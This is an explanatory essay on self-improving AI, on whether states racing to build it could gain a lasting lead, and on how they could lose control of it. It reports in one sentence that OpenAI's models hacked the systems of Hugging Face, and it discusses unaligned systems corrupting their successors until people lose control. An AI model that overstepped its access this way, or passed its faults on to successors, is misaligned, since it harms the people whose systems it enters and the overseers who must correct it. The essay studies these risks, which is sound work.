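# States racing to build self-improving AI, and how they could lose control of it

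## What is self-improving AI, and how far has it come?

Self-improving AI is AI that does the research needed to build its own more capable successor. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reported in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI companies, are each attempting it. Governments are interested because a state whose AI improved itself fastest could gain a growing lead over its rivals. Many researchers worry that the people in charge might lose control of the AI. Both this advantage and this risk depend on how much each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next.

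### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. The gap could be as large as the one between us and frogs or field mice, a comparison from *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Both terms refer to what a system can do, however it was built. Self-improvement is one way to build such a system, but a company could in principle reach AGI with human researchers doing all the work.

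Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its builders intend. An AI's directive is the set of goals and rules its builders want it to follow, including whose orders it takes. A modern AI's behaviour emerges from training on huge amounts of data rather than from instructions programmers write line by line, so developers try to instil the directive and then test for it, and they can fail.

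*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that self-improvement can involve a whole research organisation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres, not just one program rewriting its own code. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on its own.) *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires more than one useful tool for AI to count as self-improving. There must be a sequence of systems, each of which helps to produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

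### The idea of an intelligence explosion

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). "Unquestionably" is too strong, because Good's conclusion follows only if the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

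Vernor Vinge, a science fiction author, brought the idea to a wider public in 1993 with an essay called "The Coming Technological Singularity". He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He also predicted that even governments deeply afraid of the technology would keep developing it, because a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first.

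Philosophers came to the subject late. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) credits David Chalmers with the first comprehensive treatment in a respected philosophy journal, in 2010. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that the first project to achieve an intelligence explosion might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. But Dean Ball, who had worked on the White House's July 2025 AI plan, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion was "overblown and unlikely to happen".

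### How the loop works

Building a new model takes code, experiments, and ideas about which experiments to run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) presents evidence on each. All of it is self-reported, and Anthropic sells the product it is describing.

AI first began contributing to its own development by writing code. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

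Anthropic tests how well each new model runs experiments by giving it the same exercise. The model is given code that trains a small AI and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times the result and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

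Coming up with ideas is harder to automate, and there is less evidence that AI can do it. In one project, Anthropic asked Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

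Anthropic also collected 129 cases in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The researcher could have done better in every case, and another copy of Claude judged the answers, so these results are better evidence that the models are improving than that they outperform people.

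The better code, experiments and ideas then go into the next model. If that model does the same jobs better, the next round takes less time or yields more improvement. If this cycle repeats for long enough, the result is an intelligence explosion.

### What can break it

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, built a toy model of an intelligence explosion, which Ord uses to show what an explosion requires. Suppose AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AIs doing this work then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so in the model computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

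Nobody expects that to happen. The toy model is useful because it isolates the quantity that would have to shrink, which Ord calls the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes. If Aₙ is the AI's capability after n rounds, then Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ), where f(Aₙ) is the improvement that a system of that capability can make. If every round takes the same time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however fast f grows. For capability to become infinite by some date, the rounds have to shorten quickly enough that their total length is finite. If they last a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, infinitely many of them fit into a single year. If they last a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit and capability never becomes infinite.

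Each round of AI self-improvement takes some minimum time. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate from its human pace to a much faster machine pace, stay there for a while, and then level off as it approached the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, or the available training data. But even a tenfold speed-up, which is not an explosion in the mathematical sense, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

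Diminishing returns could stop AI's self-improvement much earlier. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort because the easy discoveries are made first. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest sceptical pieces, challenges the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. Some parts of AI development also have fixed limits. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if low-level software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, improvements can at most double that efficiency. They expect AI to help with some components of training much more than others, so progress would spurt and then stall at whatever component AI cannot improve.

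Compute also limits self-improvement, because ideas need testing. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Some algorithmic improvements help only in larger models, so they could not be used until more chips arrived. More capable models do bring in revenue that buys chips, but this loop is slower and can run into local politics. Opposition from residents ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

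### Where the loop stood in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its own research Claude performs. It uses a scale by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4 ("leads"), AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 ("collaborates") or above. None reached AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as an AI finding a problem, working out and testing a solution, and deploying it with no human involved. The index is self-reported, since Anthropic drew on its internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work.

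OpenAI is also trying to automate its research. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure is also self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues, who cite it, think such work probably still accounts for a small part of research spending compared with staff and experiments. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI posted an update on the effort in early September, saying it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup.

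The share of tasks AI does is not a measure of how much it speeds up the work, because the tasks left to people limit the overall pace. If AI does nine-tenths of a job instantly and people do the remaining tenth at their old pace, the whole job goes only ten times faster. This limit has already appeared at Anthropic, where human review of code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

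In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about 1.55, with low confidence, and suggests that well-informed employees would privately agree. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had already objected to this sort of evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR found that the survey in that report had a small sample and coarse questions, and that the argument based on it overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate a great deal before AI fully automated it.

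The best measurement so far also comes from METR and was published in November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to look at internal data and interview staff, and that METR concluded the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* puts the speed-up since October 2025 at 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human staff, and found that growth in compute did not explain it.

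This is an outside judgement based on internal data, so it is stronger evidence than a staff poll, but it has weaknesses. It covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR more than usual. The index favours tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate progress. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

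A doubled pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that would keep speeding up even if human labour and compute stopped growing, and they work out what that would take. Three quantities, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

- the return to research, meaning growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. Both roughly triple each year, so this is about 1;
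- the response of AI capability to better algorithms, about 6.5 on their scale;
- the response of research effort to more capable AI, which nobody has measured well.

The unknown must therefore be larger than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If staff really became four times as productive over that period, the gain was about 9% per point, below the required 15%.

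That gap is not reliable. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough, and their list of estimates includes one in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the reported gain. Replacing the fourfold claim with Redwood Research's 1.55 instead lowers the gain to less than 3% a point. The feedback is real and seems to be strengthening, but only the companies could supply the numbers needed to tell whether it is close to sustaining itself.

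### How a state can lose its project

A state that pays for self-improving AI could lose control of it through a failure of alignment, in which the AI does not obey. Self-improvement makes this failure worse because one unaligned system that helps build its successors could corrupt all of them. According to The Decoder's summary, Anthropic's description of full self-improvement includes the possibility that rare faults compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Faster research also leaves people less time to notice such faults.

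The AI could instead perfectly obey the wrong people. An official, a company executive or a handful of engineers might change or bypass the directive so that the system serves them and not the state. Better alignment does not protect against this, because such a group would want a perfectly obedient AI.

A rival could also disable the project by attacking its data centres, power supply or software. The rival would only have to believe that the project's lead was about to become too large to close, even if the AI had no flaws and its operators had no bad intentions.

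## Why would a government want it before its rivals?

A government could want self-improving AI for benefits such as faster medical research or cheaper manufacturing, but it would not have to be first to enjoy them. The reason to be first is the belief that a lead in self-improving AI might last. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo from an American think tank to the US president, proposed "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project so that the United States would win the competition with China.

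### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

Self-improving AI would give a state the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom described only if four premises held:

1. AI that does its own research makes research much faster.
2. A small head start therefore becomes a large gap in capability.
3. The state that is ahead can turn this gap into military or economic power.
4. Its rivals cannot copy the technology, or find a counter to it, in time.

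Suppose a government thinks each of the four premises is 60% likely, given the ones before it. Its confidence in the conclusion should then be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. At those odds a decisive advantage is unlikely, but still likely enough for a defence ministry to plan for one.

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of development doubled in a year, which supports the first premise, but it is disputed how much further development will speed up. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many AI company leaders expect models to keep improving predictably as they grow, and that superintelligence could then arrive within three to five years. Segal adds that other researchers are more sceptical, and that progress will require new breakthroughs.

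### How six months can become two and a half years

Faster research would enlarge a state's lead. Suppose State A and State B have equally good AI, but A automates its research six months before B does, and automation lets it work at five times the normal pace. In those six months, A would make as much progress as human teams would make in 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 years.

(This assumes that B stands still until it automates. If B's human researchers carried on at the normal pace, they would make half a year of progress in the meantime, and the gap would be two years.)

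If B then follows the same path as A, the gap equals A's pace multiplied by B's delay. Changing either number changes the result a great deal:

| A's pace | How far B runs behind A | Gap in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times normal | Six months, without copying | 2.5 years |
| 5 times normal | Three months, by copying A's results | 1.25 years |
| 1.5 times normal | Six months, without copying | 0.75 years |

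If AI progress ran at twice the normal pace, a six-month head start would equal a year of progress at the normal pace. METR found roughly that doubling at Anthropic, if "normal" means the pace of the year before. A rival that stole A's model weights could cut the delay to almost nothing.

In this example, A's lead stays at 2.5 years once B also works at five times the normal pace. The lead grows further only if A keeps accelerating. Suppose A's pace doubles every six months, from five times normal to ten and then twenty, and B follows the same path six months later. A is 2.5 years ahead after six months, 5 years after a year, and 10 years after eighteen months. If A instead reached some limit and stopped improving, B would reach the same limit six months later and the lead would disappear.

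Ord suggests that progress would accelerate and then level off, which implies that A's lead would be temporary. A would have to turn its better AI into a lasting advantage before B caught up. The time available would depend on how quickly B could copy A's AI and whether A's advantages outside the laboratory were also self-reinforcing.

### When a lead lasts and when it fades

Some people expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive, according to Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses an economic model of two competing blocs to find out when each would happen.

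The model tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in the hardware available to run it. Better AI encourages wider use. Wider use produces experience and data that improve the AI, and extra income that pays for more hardware. But imitation and the spread of knowledge help the follower catch up.

In the simplest case, where both blocs have plenty of hardware, two equations describe the competition. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale:

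- rate of change of x = φ + λ₁x + βz
- rate of change of z = ξ + ρx + λ₂z

φ and ξ are constant pushes that do not depend on the size of either gap. β measures how much a lead in use adds to the lead in quality, and ρ measures the reverse. λ₁ and λ₂ measure how each gap affects its own growth. If λ₁ is positive, a lead in quality feeds itself, as it would in an intelligence explosion. If it is negative, imitation closes the gap faster than the lead can reinforce itself.

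A lead can keep growing even if λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, provided that β × ρ is larger than λ₁ × λ₂. Suppose imitation closes each gap at a rate of 20% a year, so that λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps settle down. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps keep widening. So a state could gain a lasting economic lead without self-improving AI, just by using AI more widely and reinvesting the proceeds.

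Sytsma ran thousands of simulations under different assumptions. In some, imitation and slow investment eroded the early lead. In others, even a modest lead compounded, sometimes until the leader's income was 100 times the follower's. The follower did much better if it responded early. It could often delay or avoid a lead that came from AI use and investment, but its responses had little effect once an intelligence explosion was under way.

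These results show that both outcomes are possible, but not how likely each one is, because nobody knows the true values of the parameters. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that states can deploy it reliably, and it leaves out loss of control. Real economies would probably be slower to turn better AI into income.

### What a lead could do to nuclear deterrence

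A nuclear-armed state deters attack by being able to retaliate after a first strike. It hides some of its missiles in submarines and moves others around on trucks, so that an attacker cannot destroy them all at once. The military fear is that advanced AI would remove this protection. AI might combine data from many sensors to find the submarines and mobile missiles. Better missile defence might then stop the few missiles that survived, or a cyberattack might block the order to launch them. A state with all these abilities could threaten its rivals without fearing retaliation.

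*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives a hypothetical example of how faster research could upset military plans that assume slow change. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing technology progress ten times as fast, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, the technology for finding submarines would already be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

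The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this would end nuclear deterrence. He gives his reasons in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Like the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon thinks nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has a far larger arsenal and still hasn't been able to coerce North Korea into giving up its weapons. If wealth and military superiority give a country so little power over a nuclear state now, extra wealth and better weapons from AI would not obviously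 give it much more.

To escape this situation, the leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would destroy all of them only about 37% of the time. AI might raise the chance for each launcher, but Fearon does not see how AI could reliably estimate the whole operation's chance of success. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data may be computationally intractable and that decoys can make the problem harder.

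The rival would also respond. It could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles by hiding nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggling them into the attacker's country. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively. A state could protect its nuclear command systems from cyberattack by separating them more thoroughly from outside networks and using paper tables of random codes. A cyberattack that disabled those systems would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical strike or overthrow the rival's government.

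Fearon makes a good case that no leading state could be confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear power. The argument is weakest on timing, because new submarines take years to build and the lead in the example above opened up in six months. But the leading state would face delays too, because it would have to manufacture and install the sensors and weapons its AI designed. Decoys and better-isolated command systems might well be quicker to put in place than a worldwide network for tracking submarines.

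States could also preserve deterrence in ways that would make the world more dangerous, such as smuggling nuclear weapons into each other's cities or launching missiles that nobody can recall. Fearon acknowledges that the measures states take to restore deterrence may bring new dangers.

Fearon's argument applies mainly to invasions and threats against the vital interests of nuclear states. AI could still help a state defeat a country without nuclear weapons, or take territory that a nuclear rival cares less about. He compares this with Azerbaijan's use of drones to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also considers whether AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A government could therefore have good military reasons to want better AI than its rivals without believing that the AI would let it dominate the world.

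A superintelligence might find some method that Fearon has not thought of, and he accepts that he has no answer to some imagined powers, such as an ability to control the minds of a rival's leaders. But if a superintelligence could have such a power, racing to build one would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. The rational policy would be to destroy all work on the technology everywhere.

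### Using AI may matter more than inventing it

The nuclear argument concerns how a rival could protect itself. The leading state also faces internal obstacles, because better AI does not produce power until people and organisations use it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. He compared an institution that cannot assimilate AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

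According to RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, national security circles treat AI as a sprint that the first country to build AGI wins. The paper proposes treating it instead as a marathon to spread AI through the economy and government, with no clear finish line. On this view, the second country to build AGI could still gain more power from it than the first.

Industrial capacity also limits the military advantage a country can gain from better AI. A design for a swarm of drones has no military effect until somebody builds factories, finds the materials and trains people to use the drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in the best AI models would become military domination. He is responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard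 points out that Amodei's argument neglects manufacturing, energy, minerals, engineering talent, logistics and alliances.

Advocates of a race could answer that sufficiently advanced AI would remove these limits by designing better factories and running the robots in them. Bauschard responds that if AI becomes powerful enough to make industry, energy and alliances irrelevant, we should not assume that the United States would still control it. I think this is the hardest problem for the view that a state must be first, because a state with a weaker AI would still depend on the ordinary sources of power, and it might not stay in charge if the AI were much stronger.

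Sytsma's model complicates the objection about adoption, however. In the model, wide use of AI helps a lead grow because it generates experience and money. A state that accepts the marathon view could therefore still fear falling permanently behind. It would worry less about when a rival builds AGI than about how quickly the rival's companies and armed forces adopt it.

Governments also depend on companies for the technology. Segal notes that private laboratories have the ability to develop new models and most of the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses. A country can therefore be ahead in AI while its government understands the lead poorly and has limited power to direct it.

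### Racing out of fear

A state might also race because it fears what others will do with the technology. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. When one state tries to make itself safer, another feels less safe and responds in kind. Both can end up less secure than before, even though neither wanted to dominate the other.

Suppose state B would be happy if nobody had superintelligence, but believes there is a 13% chance that the first state to get it would dominate everyone else. B sees state A building data centres and automating AI research. A may be doing this for commercial reasons or because it fears B, but B cannot be sure. If B does nothing and has misjudged A, it could lose its independence, whereas starting its own project would take a lot of money and perhaps involve some danger. B may well start the project, which would give A a stronger reason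 to fear B.

States usually cannot tell whether a rival's AI project is purely defensive, which makes the dilemma worse. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military uses of AI are closely integrated and often work in exactly the same way. A state might have to let inspectors see its economic and military secrets to prove that it was not seeking a military advantage.

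Suspicion between the likely competitors makes this worse. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) says each side has an extremely negative view of the other's intentions. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants for it. China would see a threat of domination in a lead that Americans regarded as protection for democracies. Some people want their own country to be ahead so that it can slow down and work on safety, but a rival has little reason to trust that it would.

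Fear can have these effects even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. A leader who wrongly expected a rival to gain the ability to disarm their country in a first strike might consider attacking before that happened. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. In *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND podcast about the paper, Frelinger says the fears are partly "self-induced", since they concern a future nobody can observe yet.

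A government's choice to race depends on whether it is more afraid of its rival or of the AI. If both states believe that the AI might escape everyone's control, each has something to gain from the other's restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the competition. When its models include cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment, states can, under some conditions, cooperate to stop the technology from spreading.

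### Planning without knowing who would win

In 2026, two American think tanks tried to work out what a government should do when it does not know whether being first would be decisive. In *Superpowers and AGI*, written for the Center for a New American Security, which studies defence policy, Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI arrives and examines how it would affect the balance of power between the United States and China, especially if China got there first.

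*Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (Il Quotidiano del Sud, 2026) reports Stokes's argument that having AGI first would not automatically bring international supremacy. The state would still need to turn it into growth, political influence and military strength. He identifies five ways AGI could shift power: economic growth and production, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control of the systems, and wider political effects. Loss of control could weaken the state that reached AGI first.

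Stokes also thinks the United States might not know when China is close. Spies can look for the unusual facilities of a secret nuclear programme, but chips, data centres and skilled programmers all have civilian uses. China may also take a different technical route, with more emphasis on robots and other AI that interacts with the physical world, so American analysts could watch for the wrong signs. Stokes examines progressively riskier responses, from diplomacy and faster American development to espionage and cyber operations.

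RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* treats more of the future as unknown. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND identifies five main uncertainties: whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage, how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether states can agree to hold back, and whether one state can suppress another's programme.

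The choice of policy depends heavily on whether a state can gain a decisive advantage from AI and keep it. If the United States can, RAND thinks a unilateral strategy may be sensible. If AI spreads too widely for that, no state could use it to dictate terms to the world. RAND sets out seven strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, and a verifiable global halt. Another, a last resort if everything else has failed, is to build scattered settlements to keep some people alive and in charge of their own lives.

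RAND recommends that the United States preserve its "Freedom of Action" instead of choosing among these strategies in advance. It would do this by paying now for things that would be useful in many possible futures, including AI safety research, better information about AI programmes at home and abroad, ways to verify agreements, and emergency plans. Clark agrees that this will require a lot of money. He thinks current American policy is mostly an attempt to go faster, like spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

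Stokes assumes that AGI arrives, so he can concentrate on how better AI would lead to greater power, a step that advocates of a race often skip. RAND's approach of keeping every option open is more useful for a government that must set a budget before it knows whether AGI is close, or whether anyone could control it. But Sytsma's simulations suggest that some options will become much less effective if the government waits while a rival's lead grows. A rival also cannot easily tell whether the United States is preparing for every outcome or preparing to win, so RAND's approach could help start a race even though it is meant to avoid committing to one.

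## Are the United States and China racing for it?

People who speak of an AI race between the United States and China may mean any of three things:

1. The two countries compete in AI.
2. Each government wants to reach AGI or superintelligence before the other.
3. Each government directs a project to build self-improving AI.

The United States and China clearly compete in AI. Although companies in both countries are working on self-improving AI, neither government has announced a project to build it. Some American officials have wanted to reach AGI first, but American policy has not consistently reflected that aim. China's government now mentions AGI in its plans but gives far more attention to using AI in the economy. Writers often take evidence of ordinary competition, such as a ban on chip exports, as proof that both governments are rushing to build superintelligence.

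### Competition that does not require superintelligence

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. Chinese official writing has kept a competitive tone since. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article for the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Yu (2026) cites Xi Jinping's view that developing AI faster is a strategic question for China. In *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) place China in the first tier of AI development worldwide.

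American politicians talk the same way. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that rushing AI regulations into law would mean losing the race to China, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American.

None of this shows what the countries are racing towards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) warned that if China gained a decisive advantage in AI, America's economic and military dominance would "evaporate". But the article described China getting there in ways that need only ordinary AI: exporting driverless cars, drones, solar panels and batteries, undercutting foreign competitors, and collecting data from the products it sold.

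### What Washington wants

The best evidence that an American government wanted AGI first comes from the Biden administration. Senior officials became more worried about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Transformer, many in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give a decisive strategic advantage. The administration concluded that it had to stop China from getting there first, and it did this by limiting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which it had already restricted in October 2022. These controls were meant to slow China down, and companies, rather than the government, were still building the AI.

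In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) lists this recommendation among growing calls for greater government involvement in frontier AI research. The commission can only make recommendations, so its proposal shows that some people in Washington wanted such a programme, not that the government had decided to start one. The proposal also suggests that the government wasn't already running one.

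The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. It describes the prize as having the largest AI ecosystem, which would let the United States set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. A country could win that race by selling more chips and software than anyone else, without building a superintelligence.

In September 2026 President Trump began using "super intelligence" as another name for AI, which makes his statements from that month easy to misread. Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that he suggested the change at the United Nations on 22 September, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal. A week later he ordered federal agencies to adopt the new term and gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*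 (2026). CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it attached importance to the new term.

When Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence", he was boasting about the AI that American companies already sell. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him adding that "Americans invented SI", which makes sense only if he meant existing AI. The speech is therefore not evidence of a programme to build AI far more capable than people.

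Another of his statements comes closer to the belief that the winner takes everything. In a September post dismissing warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy", he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to CBS News. He did not say what winning would involve. In November he asked for care with the technology's "bad elements" but opposed anything that would "control or stifle SI", as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports.

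Trump's decisions about chips are more informative than his slogans. In April 2025 his administration banned exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier American restrictions. In December it announced it would license sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*.

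Brookings points out that the critics' case depends on superintelligence being close. If it is, the United States could lose a lasting lead by selling China the chips it needs to catch up. If it is decades away, the controls mostly cost American companies sales in the world's largest chip market. The article supported looser controls on the premise that AI progress had plateaued, which now looks weak given the speed-up that METR later found at Anthropic. The reasoning still helps to interpret the decision, because a government convinced that a decisive race would end within a few years would be unlikely to sell its main rival the scarcest input.

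The sales fit the Action Plan's aim of spreading American technology better than they fit a determination to reach superintelligence first. But there could be other explanations, such as disagreement among officials, or an administration that wants revenue or a concession in trade talks enough to accept a military risk.

### What Beijing wants

China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for the country to "explore pathways" toward *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". In 2017 the second translation was safe, and until recently outsiders could reasonably say that China's government had no interest in AGI. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the new plan rules out "general-purpose AI" as a translation, because the plan treats general-purpose large models as a separate subject.

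"Explore" is a weaker word than "race", and AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. The government's AI programme for 2026 still consists mainly of concrete targets for using AI. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled": interested in AGI, but not basing its policy on the belief that AGI is coming. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thinks spreading useful AI to everyone matters more to China than pursuing AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has taken a similar position.

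Party journals give a theoretical reason for this preference. Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), uses Marxist theory to classify AI as a new tool of production. In this view, people should want technology that extends human abilities, not a second kind of mind. Wen (2026) takes the same position in its title, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a human tool").

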